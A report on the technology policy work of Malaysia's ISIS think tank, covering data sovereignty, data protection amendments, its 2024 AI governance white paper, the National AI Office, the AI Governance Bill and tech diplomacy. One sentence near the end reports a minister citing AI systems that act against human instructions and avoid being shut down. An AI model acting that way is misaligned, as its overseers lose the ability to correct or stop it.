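# ISIS Malaysia's technology policy research and the people who do it

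## The institute, its technology researchers and their path from cyber security to AI

The Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia is a think tank in Kuala Lumpur that works on foreign policy and security, economics, social policy, climate and technology. It has no connection with the armed group of the same initials. The institute says it was founded on 8 April 1983 and calls itself an autonomous research organisation. According to On Think Tanks, which keeps a directory of such institutes, it was founded on the idea that both the government and the country could benefit from policy research done outside the government.

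Besides publishing, the institute conducts Track 2 diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and experts from different countries. Its main event is the Asia-Pacific Roundtable, a yearly conference that drew more than 395 delegates from 44 countries in June 2025, according to ISIS Malaysia's *Activity Report 2025*. The institute also belongs to regional networks, including the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) and a network of think tanks in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Some of its technology papers grew out of webinars or workshops it convened, where the speakers included officials and company staff.

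ISIS Malaysia's independence from government is less clear than its description of itself as autonomous suggests. The conference site that uses this description also says the institute is "mandated to advance Malaysia's strategic interests". The prime minister chooses the chairman, and Anwar Ibrahim appointed Mohd Faiz Abdullah, a lawyer by training, for three years from 17 February 2023 (ISIS Malaysia, 2023). Faiz said in the institute's statement that the new board reflected "the government's aim" of keeping the institute world-class (Malay Mail, 2023). He also advises the prime minister and in that role presented Malaysia's diplomatic strategies at a cabinet retreat in February 2025, according to the activity report. The institute's close ties to government predate Faiz. Herizal Hazri, its chief executive from September 2020 to December 2022, served under two earlier prime ministers, and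 Universiti Malaya's profile of Herizal describes the post as the primary liaison to the prime minister on foreign policy.

The institute is outside the civil service but not fully independent of the head of government. Its researchers have more direct access to policymakers than those at most think tanks. The drawback is that their work is likely to offer more advice on how to carry out the government's plans than doubts about the plans themselves. Staff do criticise legislation, as in the commentary on data protection discussed below, but mostly for its drafting and gaps.

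### The researchers

Most of ISIS Malaysia's technology work comes from its Cyber and Technology Policy programme, a small team that covers cyber security, digital policy and AI. The programme's page lists pieces by three people, and Farlina Said wrote or co-wrote the great majority of them.

Said leads the programme. Her title is director in press reports carried by ISIS Malaysia (2025) in August 2025 and in Monash University Malaysia's profile of Farlina Said, but "fellow and team lead" in Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's profile. She has been at the institute since 2015, at first in its foreign policy and security programme, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Moderator* page. She specialises in cyber norms, the mostly non-binding rules on how states should behave in cyberspace. She chaired the Malaysian side of a CSCAP study group on international law in cyberspace from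 2018 to 2021 and helped to run regional training on the norms for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. She has also represented Malaysia's views on the subject at the United Nations and carried out projects for the National Cyber Security Agency and Microsoft, according to Centre for Responsible Technology's *Our people*.

Samantha Khoo, a researcher in the programme, covers AI governance, social media regulation and cyber security. In *Strategising tech diplomacy*, Khoo (2025) moved on to how a state should deal with technology companies and standards bodies as part of its foreign policy. Stratsea's page on Khoo also lists an article on AI in defence. Farah Nabilah is an analyst whose two fields are digital technology policy and the care economy, according to Fulcrum's page on Farah. This helps explain why Farah's commentary covers subjects such as a bill on gig workers as well as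 data protection.

Harris Zainul works on the regulation of large technology firms and on online harms. In May 2025, Harris, Farah, Khoo and a colleague, Nazran Johari, ran two workshops on draft ASEAN guidelines for the safe use of social media. Harris is also a researcher at the institute's Centre for Responsible Technology, which opened in January 2026. The centre's staff page lists UNESCO, Google and TikTok among the partners for whom Harris has consulted. Platform regulation would bind Google and TikTok, so this consulting is relevant to Harris's work on platforms.

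The economics team approaches technology through the labour market. Calvin Cheng studies employment and social protection and has consulted for the World Bank and Google. Hanson Chong has researched which Malaysian jobs and workers are most exposed to new AI tools and what policies might spread the gains, and presented the findings at a World Bank seminar in April 2025.

Several people who shaped the earlier work have left. Elina Noor directed the foreign policy and security programme and sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace between 2017 and 2019, according to her profile at NYSEAN, a New York network for the study of Southeast Asia. Moonyati Yatid and Tengku NurQistina wrote with Said on surveillance, and the economist Juita Mohamad wrote with her on digital trade.

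### From cyber defence to digital sovereignty, 2016 to 2021

The institute first took up technology as a branch of security studies. The *New Straits Times*, a Malaysian daily, published Said (2016), *Bolstering Defence in Cyberspace*, on 2 February 2016. Said was also writing about radicalisation and the Korean peninsula at the time, and the early cyber pieces were part of this security work. One of them treated cyber security as a field in which Malaysia could combine defence diplomacy and foreign policy to act as a "middle power", a state with more influence than its size alone would give it.

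In 2019 the institute's work on cyber security shifted from attacks to suppliers. That May the Trump administration put the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on a trade blacklist, and Said responded with a commentary on technological rivalry, international politics and cyber security. Malaysia trades heavily with both the United States and China, so its choice of network supplier had become a foreign policy decision.

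The pandemic drew the researchers' attention to citizens. Malaysia's lockdown, the Movement Control Order (MCO), began in March 2020 and pushed both public health and shopping onto phones. Moonyati, Said and Tengku NurQistina examined digital surveillance, covering privacy, the data ecosystem and whether the tools worked. Juita and Said argued in *Digital Trade: A Boon During the MCO and Beyond* (2020) that internet trade had been a gain during the lockdown and would remain one afterwards. The two pieces are in tension, because digital trade depends on data moving freely, while worries about surveillance lead towards tighter control of it. Malaysian policy has long had the same tension. Asia Society traces a commitment to cross-border data flows back to the Multimedia Super Corridor, a development scheme the government launched in 1996.

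By 2021 Said was writing about this problem in terms of sovereignty, in *Getting it right on tech sovereignty* and *Digital sovereignty viewed from Asia*. Her clearest short statement of her view is in an interview with Lim (2021), in *Is Our Data Truly Safe*. She pointed out that Malaysians whose data had leaked had to seek compensation from the company themselves. With proper data sovereignty policies, the case would fall under the government's jurisdiction, and citizens could turn to the state for protection. Her argument concerns redress more than foreign powers. It is weaker where the state itself has lost the data, and this weakness became harder to ignore within months, when data sets supposedly from government agencies began to appear for sale.

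### Where government data should sit

The fullest account of the team's thinking on data is *Embracing technology, preserving data sovereignty* (Said, 2022), a policy paper from August 2022. It summarises and extends a webinar that ISIS Malaysia organised on 12 May 2022 with MyDIGITAL Corporation, a government agency for the digital economy, and Huawei Malaysia. MyDIGITAL's chief executive gave the welcome address, and a director from Huawei's Asia-Pacific office sat on the panel.

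The rest of the guest list fairly represents the agencies that govern data in Malaysia. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) regulates telecommunications and online content, and it registers cloud providers under a light licence that gives it less control over foreign companies. The National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) coordinates cyber security across government and critical industries. MAMPU, the administrative modernisation unit, was then responsible for the public sector's information technology. The Chief Government Security Office (CGSO) had no speaker on the panel but also influenced the paper. It issues the rules for classified material, including what may go into the cloud.

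The Personal Data Protection Department administers the personal data law, and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, which dates from the 1996 scheme, promotes the industry. The Ministry of Digital opened a National AI Office in December 2024, according to ABI Research's *Malaysia's First AI Office Established to Regulate Policy and Guide Innovation*. In February 2026 the national news agency Bernama reported that the functions of CyberSecurity Malaysia, the technical agency, would pass to a new centre in the Prime Minister's Department, with NACSA and the National Security Council as its regulators.

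The paper starts from the difficulty that the government wanted 80% use of cloud storage across its own departments, but a cloud provider may store or process data in another country, under that country's laws. Everyone at the webinar agreed that Malaysia should preserve its data sovereignty, but they meant different things by the term. The top civil servant at the communications ministry took it to mean protecting data from vulnerabilities and unwanted access, which is ordinary data security. MyDIGITAL's chief executive took it to mean that data falls under the laws of the country where someone collects it. In its 2021 guidelines, the CGSO goes further and claims absolute rights over the data for the government. Said calls the concept "in flux" and thinks it should cover the population's data even when a private company holds it abroad.

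Her background shows in her argument, which draws on the 11 norms of responsible state behaviour that the UN General Assembly took up in 2015. Under these norms, states should respect privacy and take reasonable steps to stop their territory being used for wrongful cyber acts. By this reasoning, sovereignty over data gives a state duties as well as powers, and a government that cannot secure its own systems is failing in those duties.

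Said then compares two ways to keep control:

- **Data localisation** keeps data in the country for its whole life, through storage, transmission and processing. Police and regulators can investigate a breach under national law without asking foreign authorities for help.
- **Data residency** fixes the location of the most sensitive data and lets the rest travel, in some versions on condition that a copy stays at home for inspection.

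She leans towards residency and gives three reasons for doubting strict localisation. The strongest is that storing data in the country does not make it safe. Malaysia ranked fifth in the International Telecommunication Union's cyber security index for 2020, yet the supposed government data sets went on sale from late 2021, and Said found no public statement of any investigation into such a leak under the Official Secrets Act. Her second reason, that localisation could stifle innovation, is plausible, but she does not estimate the cost to Malaysia.

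Her third reason is that a country with all its servers at home is vulnerable in a conflict. Her example is Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyber attacks in 2007 and later set up "data embassies", server sites in friendly countries with the legal immunity of an embassy. The example fits only in part, because the 2007 attackers mostly flooded Estonian websites with traffic, and a backup abroad is a better defence against losing buildings or territory than against that kind of attack.

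Residency also matches the CGSO's earlier guidelines, which sort official data into five classes: top secret, secret, confidential, restricted and open. Secret and top secret data may not go into the cloud. Restricted and confidential data may, as long as the facility is under Malaysian law and jurisdiction, and either a local or a foreign company may build it.

This arrangement has a gap. Said notes in the paper that some laws, such as the American CLOUD Act, apply to data across borders. If so, a server in Malaysia that belongs to an American company may be subject to the laws of both countries, despite its location. The same worry applies to companies from China. The CGSO's guidelines reflect this concern by instructing agencies to consider where a supplier is registered and headquartered, but they leave the final judgement to each agency.

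Huawei, which the institute had been writing about three years earlier as an object of great-power rivalry, co-organised the webinar. The company sells cloud services, and a rule that lets foreign firms build government facilities on Malaysian soil suits it far better than one that reserves the work for local suppliers. Said discloses the partnership in her first sentence, and the CGSO had settled its policy on foreign builders before the webinar, so the conclusion need not have come from Huawei. But a paper from a webinar that Huawei helped organise is a weak guide to how much risk a foreign supplier brings, and that is where an independent view would have been most useful.

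The recommendations are mostly administrative. Said wants agencies to map and classify their data, submit to regular and "aggressive" audits, and clarify who is responsible for what. She also proposes that one body oversee data sovereignty, because the CGSO, MAMPU, NACSA and MCMC were each responsible for part of it. This is the paper's most consequential proposal and its least developed, since she leaves the choice of body and its powers to further talks among the agencies.

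The argument was still going four years later, when Dzulqarnain (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, reported on a directive that in-house developers must build government digital services to keep data secure, and on experts who urged the government not to shut out the information technology industry. In-house development is stricter than anything Said recommended in 2022. It deals with the supplier problem by removing outside suppliers, so the state must rely entirely on its own technical skill.

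### The Personal Data Protection Act

Said's paper was about the state's data. Personal data in commercial transactions is covered by the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), which Parliament passed in June 2010 and which came into force on 15 November 2013, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Malaysia*. When Parliament amended the Act in July 2024, the institute responded with *Businesses need clarity as nation strive to meet global best practices* (2024), a commentary that the programme's page lists under Farah Nabilah's name as *PDPA amendments missing key details*.

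Farah welcomed the amendments but identified several gaps. Companies now had to report data breaches and appoint a data protection officer, but the text set no deadline for reporting and did not spell out the officer's qualifications. The government had also dropped its "white list" of approved destinations for data, along with the minister's power of approval, and companies could instead send data to countries with similar laws. Farah saw a loophole in the word "similar", because a country's data protection law may fall short of minimum standards. Farah proposed a proper test of adequacy, with standard contract clauses for countries that fail it, and a right to have personal data erased. Farah justified the right to erasure by citing the spread of misinformation, which is an odd reason because the right covers a person's own data and does little about false claims in general.

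The main theme is the burden on small firms. Farah proposed lighter duties for smaller companies and cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a precedent, wrongly saying that it applies only to companies with more than 250 staff. The GDPR applies to organisations of any size. The 250 threshold appears only in a provision on keeping records of data processing, and even that exemption has wide exceptions. The threshold is the commentary's leading example, and a legislator who relied on it would think that Europe had exempted most of its businesses. Other precedents still support the proposal. Australia's privacy law has long exempted most small businesses, and the GDPR, as Farah says, requires only certain organisations to have a data protection officer, depending on what they do with data.

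The commentary is more convincing on the Act's continued failure to bind government agencies, which many people had hoped the amendments would fix. Farah noted that the digital minister had promised a separate law on data sharing in the public sector, and argued that some regulation of the state's own processing was vital to public trust. This raises again the difficulty in Said's 2021 argument about redress, since the Act protects citizens less when a ministry leaks their data than when a shop does.

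The amendments took effect in three stages during 2025, with the major ones in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Malaysia Charts Its Digital Course*. The commissioner's guidelines set the missing deadline for breach reports at 72 hours. Any regulator would have had to set one, so the deadline is not evidence that the commentary had an effect.

### The turn to AI

The institute's work first treated AI as another digital harm. ISIS Malaysia's *ISIS Focus 17* (2022), a December issue of the institute's magazine about digital rights, lists several technologies of concern, including the systems that choose what people see on social media, facial recognition on Penang's street cameras, and the use of AI in the courts of Sabah, a state on Borneo. As in the 2020 surveillance piece, the concern is that companies and public bodies track people and that the region's protection of digital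 rights is weak.

The earliest piece in the programme's list on AI regulation as a subject in its own right appeared a few months later, on 28 April 2023. In *Farlina Said was quoted in Malay mail*, Ayamany (2023) asked two researchers and a lawyer whether Malaysia could act before the United States and the European Union had comprehensive laws. The piece came out five months after the release of ChatGPT, when the institute, like others, was responding to the new interest in AI.

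The institute's work on AI took up questions it was already studying. Its concern about where government data is stored came up again in Khoo's 2025 research note on a "sovereign AI cloud", which adds computing power to the list of things to keep inside the country. Its interest in Huawei and US-China rivalry led to work on semiconductors and American export controls on AI chips. The talks on military AI that Said convened in April 2025 are an obvious continuation of her years of work on cyber norms.

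A cyber security approach does not cover every problem with AI. Ayamany's article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to detect a person crossing the road, and the case involved no stolen data or suspect foreign supplier. Rules on where data is stored or who may transfer it do little to stop a system from making a bad decision. A country that wants to prevent such harms needs a way to test systems and someone with the duty to do it. *AI Governance white paper* (Said, 2024), which the institute published in December 2024, considers who should have that duty in Malaysia.

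## The 2024 white paper on governing AI in Malaysia

In *Future of Malaysia's AI governance*, Said and Nabilah (2024) argue that Malaysia should not hurry to pass binding laws on AI. They want the country to put one body in charge of AI policy first, and to consider setting up a centre for data governance and an institute that tests AI systems. The white paper is dated November 2024, and ISIS Malaysia posted it on 9 December.

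The white paper grew out of a workshop on 27 June 2024, which the institute organised with MyDIGITAL and support from Microsoft. The paper gives the attendance as 39 but lists 38 names. About half worked for ministries, regulators or other public bodies, including two deputy secretaries-general. Few participants came from civil society. They included one from the Bar Council and one from the Tech Global Institute, a policy non-profit.

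Two Microsoft employees attended, and one of them also commented on the paper, as did three people from the fourth industrial revolution centre that MyDIGITAL hosts. Said and Nabilah disclose this and list Microsoft's planned investment of US$2.2 billion in Malaysian data centres and training. They take their main figure on AI use from a survey by Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn. A company in Microsoft's position benefits when a government delays binding rules. However, the officials who attended had their own reasons to be cautious about such rules, since Malaysia wants to become an AI hub. Some of the paper's proposals, such as independent assessments of AI systems, would also burden Microsoft.

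### The case for waiting

Said and Nabilah begin with Malaysia's place in the AI economy. The International Data Corporation, a market research firm, ranks countries in four steps, from AI explorer to practitioner, innovator and leader. In a 2024 study of businesses, government and social and economic readiness, it classed Malaysia and Indonesia as explorers. The government wants Malaysia to become an innovator, two steps up. Said and Nabilah conclude that an explorer should concentrate on talent, research, data and adoption, and take "the long road" to laws on specific harms.

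That conclusion doesn't follow from the ranking, because a country that is new to building AI can still use it heavily, and its people can be harmed by systems that others built. The Microsoft and LinkedIn survey found 84% adoption in Malaysia, against 75% worldwide. If that figure is roughly right, Malaysians already face the risks the paper describes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes.

Said and Nabilah then divide AI policy abroad since 2016 into overlapping periods. From 2016 to 2018, governments mostly tried to build an industry. China published a three-year plan, Japan a technology strategy and Britain a "sector deal" that paid for digital infrastructure. Policies on research, talent and data sharing overlapped with these. Canada, for example, set up research clusters in three cities. Between 2018 and 2021, attention moved to privacy and ethics, with the European Union's GDPR and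 the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Restrictions came last. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfake providers in 2023, the EU agreed its AI Act in 2024, and several countries opened AI safety institutes.

This is useful as history, particularly the reminder that the EU took about six years to get from an expert group to a law, but it is weaker as a guide to what Malaysia should do. The early movers regulated late partly because there was little to regulate in 2016, while a country that starts in 2024 imports finished products. The periods also don't lead to the same outcome everywhere. Said and Nabilah list Canada among the countries moving towards binding law, but its bill lapsed in January 2025.

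The white paper's direct evidence that early law does damage comes from the GDPR. It cites research that compliance costs favoured large firms over small ones, and that start-ups turned to features that would make them attractive to acquirers. This is a fair warning about badly designed rules, but it is poor evidence on the timing of an AI law, because the GDPR governs personal data in every kind of business and came into force long after the market it regulates had matured.

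Malaysia has closer precedents in cybersecurity and data protection. In 2008 the National Cyber Security Policy gave each critical sector a lead agency, and companies at first had few firm duties, in order to build enough trust for them to report attacks. The cabinet imposed an international security standard in 2010, a National Security Council directive further defined responsibilities in 2013, and the Cyber Security Act followed in 2024. Data protection also worked by sector, and industries such as telecommunications turned the law's general principles into codes of practice.

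Said and Nabilah conclude from this that regulators need the trust of the firms that hold the information, and that the state needs its own technical experts, as it had in CyberSecurity Malaysia. Both lessons are sound, but the same history can also be read as a case against waiting, because moving from a voluntary scheme to an Act took 16 years, and the supposed government data sets went on sale in the meantime. Said and Nabilah partly concede this when they write that recent changes to the data protection law show a need for more than self-assessment.

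### What Said and Nabilah recommend

They would start with Malaysia's existing laws. The Road Transport Act 1987 settles responsibility and insurance after an accident but leaves liability unclear when an autonomous vehicle kills someone, and they consider the laws that protect children insufficient against deepfakes. A task force would map the harms and identify those serious enough to need binding statutes. Until then, Malaysia would rely mainly on non-binding measures such as guidelines and standards, backed by transparency reports and a self-assessment toolkit like Singapore's AI Verify. They say any later AI law should also bind the government, which the Personal Data Protection Act does not.

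The white paper gives no test for when Malaysia should introduce an AI law. It lists some factors, including risk assessments, national threats and market readiness, but sets no threshold for any of them, so almost any timetable could count as following its advice.

The science, digital and communications ministries and their agencies each ran their own programmes, and the coordinating body is meant to end that. It would review existing policies, set data-sharing requirements and AI adoption targets, and check whether retraining schemes work. Sector regulators would write the detailed guidance, as the Securities Commission already does for capital markets. Said and Nabilah also suggest a flagship national project, such as smart-home appliances. They give the body responsibility for both adoption and harms but don't discuss the conflict between the two. Having to meet adoption targets gives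 the body a reason to play down harms.

A data governance and ethics centre, modelled on a British centre for data ethics and data-sharing schemes in Australia, would work out how to share data for AI without giving up privacy. Said and Nabilah note that the Official Secrets Act may make civil servants reluctant to share anything, which a new centre could not change by itself.

The AI safety institute would study how systems are designed, trained and deployed. It could begin with a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing technology before wide release, and later advise on standards or carry out assessments. It would also keep a harms repository, a record of the damage AI has done, for policymakers to consult. Britain created a separate organisation for this work and Singapore gave it to a university. Said and Nabilah suggest building on sandboxes that Malaysia already has, which would be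 cheaper than starting afresh.

### What the workshop votes can show

The participants split into groups on institutions, law and the wider "ecosystem", and voted on lists of challenges and solutions. The legal group also voted on a list of ideals.

| Group and list | Item with most votes | Votes for it | Votes in whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, challenges | Fragmented communication | 5 | 11 |
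| Institutions, solutions | Data governance and ethics centre | 7 | 9 |
| Legal, ideals | Three items tied | 1 | 3 |
| Legal, challenges | Accountability for AI decisions | 6 | 15 |
| Legal, solutions | Standardised transparency instead of trade secrets | 6 | 17 |
| Ecosystem, challenges | AI safety tuned to the local context | 7 | 25 |
| Ecosystem, solutions | Awareness, ethics and reskilling programmes | 9 | 27 |

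Said and Nabilah's first finding from the workshop is that a new legal framework was not the participants' main concern. "New hard law" got no votes, but it was on the list of ideals, where the legal group cast only three votes in all. Explainability and adapting Malaysia's seven AI principles to the country also got no votes on that list, and that doesn't show that the participants opposed them. In the ecosystem group, "minimal legislative framework supported by standards" got three votes. The participants may have had little interest in a big new statute, or they may just have used their votes on other lists.

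The paper doesn't give the size of each group or the number of votes each person had. The groups voted on different lists, so the nine votes for reskilling can't be compared with the seven for the data centre. The exercise can show which ideas had some backing among a few dozen invited specialists, many of them officials. The clearest result is the data centre's seven votes out of nine, though its list had only two other options, one of which got no votes.

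In places, the written summary goes further than the vote counts support. It links the demand for accountability to a possible institution that would impose it and "mete out punishments", but neither such an institution nor higher punishments got any votes. Independent assessments of AI systems also appear among the recommended solutions, though they got no votes either.

Neither an AI safety institute nor a harms repository was on any list of solutions. The closest items were sandboxes, which got two votes from the legal group and none from the ecosystem group. Seven people, or fewer if anyone voted twice, thought locally tuned safety was a challenge, and Said and Nabilah proposed the institute in response, drawing on their survey of other countries. Researchers can legitimately do that, but the proposal has to be judged on its merits, without the workshop's support.

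### Which systems to govern, and what they need

Said and Nabilah compare the definitions of AI used by the EU, Britain, Japan and the OECD. They propose that governance begin with AI that can infer from data, has an impact on "virtual and physical domains" and can train other systems.

AICOS, a tool mentioned in the paper, is a good test case. It suggests sentences to judges in Sabah and Sarawak based on past cases. It infers from data, so it meets that condition. Whether it affects both the physical and virtual domains is open to argument, because it only displays a recommendation and any imprisonment results from the judge's decision. The OECD definition quoted in the paper avoids this problem with the wording "physical or virtual environments". AICOS doesn't train other systems, so on a plain reading the threshold excludes it, although few uses of AI matter more to the person concerned.

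The white paper's own examples have the same problem. A customer service chatbot that can work out personal details doesn't need to train anything, and neither does AI that manages processes in critical infrastructure. The condition may come from a misreading of the EU Act, whose preamble refers to systems that derive models or algorithms from data. That phrase describes how a system learns. If meeting any one of the three conditions is enough, the threshold covers the chatbot and AICOS, but also a vast number of trivial programs.

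Even a corrected definition would miss one of the worst cases in the paper, Australia's automated debt collection scheme, which started in 2015 and wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people. The scheme averaged yearly income across fortnights, a fixed calculation that involved no learning. A threshold based on possible harm to people would cover both that scheme and AICOS.

Said and Nabilah also make a technical error with practical consequences. They write that generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, create their own data points for further training and so "might not require a large data set to begin training". Their references for this part of the paper are mostly explanatory web pages by technology companies. Generative models can learn from raw text without people labelling the right answers, but they still need a huge amount of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens,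 or pieces of words, and processing them is a large part of why a single training run cost millions of dollars, a cost that Said and Nabilah themselves cite. Developers do train models on machine-written text, but that text normally comes from a model that first learned from a huge collection of human writing.

A small amount of data is enough to adapt a model that someone else has already trained, but not to train a new one. This difference matters for Malaysia because "sovereign AI" for high-risk uses received six votes at the workshop. A ministry that believed the claim might budget for chips and overlook the need to collect Malay text, which is far scarcer than English text.

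### The National AI Office

The government had already decided to create a coordinating body when the white paper appeared. The cabinet approved a National AI Office on 28 August 2024, according to the launch release from the National AI Office (2024). Bernama reported the approval on 5 September and said the office would be under MyDIGITAL, the co-organiser of the workshop. MyDIGITAL repeated the announcement of its role on 22 October in *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia's Transformation in AI* (2024). The office opened on 12 December, three days after ISIS Malaysia posted the paper.

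Said and Nabilah never name the office. They cite news from October and a government study from November, so they were still working on the text after the decision to create the office was public. MyDIGITAL staff had also given them comments. The omission made the paper less useful, because they argued for having such a body when the open questions were how much power and independence it should have.

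Officials from MyDIGITAL and the digital ministry attended the workshop two months before the cabinet's decision, so the discussion may have influenced the proposal, though the timing alone doesn't show whether it did. Microsoft's connection also continued. According to the Ghanaian Times' *Malaysia launches national AI office for policy regulation*, the government announced partnerships at the launch with six companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

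Said and a co-author followed up on the office's progress in October 2025. In *Rules in Action*, Said lists seven tasks for the office's first year, including a five-year action plan, a code of ethics, a regulatory framework for AI adoption and data sets related to AI. The seven tasks cover much of what the white paper proposed for a coordinator, but they don't include a harms repository.

On 28 July 2026 the prime minister launched a permanent successor, AI Malaysia. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes it as a corporation under the digital ministry that builds on the office's functions. Its main job is to carry out the national action plan and speed up AI adoption, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026).

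The government introduced the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, or MY-AISafe, at the same event. On 24 November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the institute was still in development under AI Malaysia and would research, test and assess safety risks and develop standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). This is close to the white paper's design and has a similar conflict of interest, because the safety testers will belong to a corporation whose success depends on adoption. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since Britain, Japan, the United States and Singapore all had such institutes before Said and Nabilah wrote, and Malaysian officials could have copied them directly.

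The data centre, which did best in its group, has made the least visible progress. In her June 2026 essay for *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, edited by Nachiappan, Said still described a data commission and a data strategy as expected that year.

### The AI Governance Bill

The government has gone further on legislation than the paper advised. In February 2026 the digital ministry was drafting an AI Governance Bill and expected to bring it to parliament within the year, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026). MyDIGITAL sought an outside organisation to develop the bill and set a 14 April deadline for proposals in its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*. The National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July and closed the consultation on 31 July. By October the minister expected to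 table the bill in early 2027, The Star reported in *Gobind* (2026).

The bill will reach parliament more than two years after the white paper, but three weeks is a short time to comment on a law that covers the whole economy. Said and Nabilah had asked for comprehensive consultation before any hard regulation.

The consultation paper proposes a central AI authority that would set a national baseline, investigate incidents and be able to delegate powers to "sectoral leads", according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). This plan adds enforcement powers to the white paper's combination of one coordinator and sector regulators. The drafters also had a closer model in Malaysia's Cyber Security Act, which already works through sector leads.

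The bill would cover both developers and deployers of AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) sets out three tiers of risk. The bill would ban systems built or deployed with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without such intent would count as high risk and carry duties such as risk assessment and human oversight. The rest would have light obligations. The basic list of harms is death, injury, unlawful loss of liberty and breach of any written law. It does not name discrimination or financial loss, which take up much of the white paper's discussion of harm, but more harms can be added.

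AICOS would fall under the bill's definition of an AI system, which includes software that produces recommendations. The two firms' summaries list exemptions only for personal use and for national defence or security, so the bill seems to avoid the general government exemption that weakens the data protection law. It is less certain that AICOS would be high risk, because a sentence within the legal limits is not an unlawful loss of liberty, even if a flawed tool made it longer than it should have been.

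The bill improves on the white paper most in incident reporting. Said and Nabilah list six existing bodies and programmes that might contribute to a harms repository but don't say who would have to report to it. The bill would require developers and deployers to report failures, misuse and near misses, and would let the public file complaints. These reports would build up a repository of technical records. A repository that relies on voluntary reports mostly collects incidents that have already been in the news, which seldom include the near misses that can warn a regulator before harm occurs.

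The workshop votes only partly match what the government chose. Accountability for AI decisions got six votes, and Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026) reported that Gobind said in June 2026 that responsibility must rest with the people and organisations behind a system. The lack of a duty of care by technology owners was on two lists and got no votes on either. But the bill would create such a duty, according to The Sun's *Malaysia's AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026).

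Other institutions gave similar advice, so if the government did listen to researchers, it would be hard to say which ones. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Kuala Lumpur think tank that sent two researchers to the workshop, recommended better national coordination, stronger data governance and the collection of data on AI harms, according to its summary in The Sun.

The government's concerns have also changed since 2024. In October 2026 Gobind told parliament that the state was aware of AI systems, reported by Anthropic, that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, according to a Bernama story carried by Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. The white paper mentions loss of control mainly in the chairman's foreword, which cites a warning by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The paper's recommendations are about bias, privacy,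 deepfakes and misuse.

Said's later writing is milder about legislation than the white paper. In *Rules in Action*, she and her co-author reported talks on a regulatory framework aimed at criminal uses of AI, which might lead to sectoral enforcement bodies or a separate overseer. In her June 2026 essay, published shortly before the consultation, she writes that an effective framework for AI "has proved challenging" and lists dedicated AI legislation among the steps expected that year, without warning against haste in that passage. The team took the idea of safety institutes to the region within weeks of the white paper. In *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe*, Khoo (2025) discussed them in connection with a safety network that Malaysia had just proposed to its neighbours.

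## Research on technology diplomacy, cloud computing, chips and military AI

In 2025, while Malaysia chaired ASEAN, the institute's technology researchers wrote less about domestic AI rules and more about Malaysia's dealings with foreign governments and companies. In their main statement on the subject, *Strategising tech diplomacy for Malaysia*, published in October, Khoo (2025) argues that ministries handle cross-border technology issues separately and mostly in reaction to events. Malaysia is active in ASEAN's digital meetings, mainly on infrastructure and e-commerce, but has little presence in the global bodies that write AI standards. Companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI influence encryption, content moderation and AI ethics everywhere, including in Malaysia.

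### Tech diplomacy and its seven pillars

Denmark popularised the term "tech diplomacy" in 2017 when it sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley, reasoning that the largest technology companies affect a country as much as foreign states do. Khoo distinguishes tech diplomacy from digital diplomacy (embassies' use of social media), cyber diplomacy (talks on security norms in cyberspace) and science diplomacy (cooperation in research).

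The note then gives two conflicting definitions of tech diplomacy. The first is a state's engagement with private technology companies, "rather than state-to-state relations over technology issues". The second, on the next page, refers to "technology actors, both domestic and international", and adds multilateral cooperation to the aims. A negotiation at the United Nations could count as tech diplomacy under the second definition but not under the first.

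Khoo's practical plan adapts the Cyber-Diplomacy and Cybersecurity Awareness Framework (CDAF), which the academics Zwarts, Du Toit and Von Solms published in 2022 to help developing countries build diplomatic and cyber security skills. Khoo adds AI governance to the framework's six pillars, calls the result CDAF-D+, and assigns each pillar to existing Malaysian bodies. The table groups the proposed activities by the parties Malaysia would deal with.

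| Pillar | Lead bodies | With companies | With states and international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet governance | MCMC | Work on global standards with platforms | ASEAN digital ministers, UN Global Digital Compact |
| Data governance | Data protection department, Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation | Talks on data transfers, agreements with cloud providers | Common positions for ASEAN, OECD and APEC |
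| Cyber legislation | Attorney-General's Chambers, NACSA | None | Alignment with trade agreements and model laws |
| Cyber diplomacy | Foreign ministry, NACSA | Meetings with technology firms | UN talks on cyber norms |
| Cybercrime | Police | Exchange of threat intelligence | Regional and global police cooperation |
| Cyber risk management | CyberSecurity Malaysia, NACSA | None | Regional drills and contingency planning |
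| AI governance | National AI Office, science ministry, foreign ministry | None | UNESCO, Global Partnership on AI |

Three of the seven pillars involve no dealings with companies, including AI governance, which Khoo added. This is largely because the framework grew out of cyber diplomacy, which is mainly conducted between states. Even the internet governance pillar does not clearly separate diplomacy between states from dealings with companies. Under it, MCMC would represent Malaysia in "multilateral fora" such as the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention. The first is a pledge among companies and the second is a treaty that Microsoft proposed in 2017 and governments never negotiated, so a Malaysian regulator could not represent the country in either.

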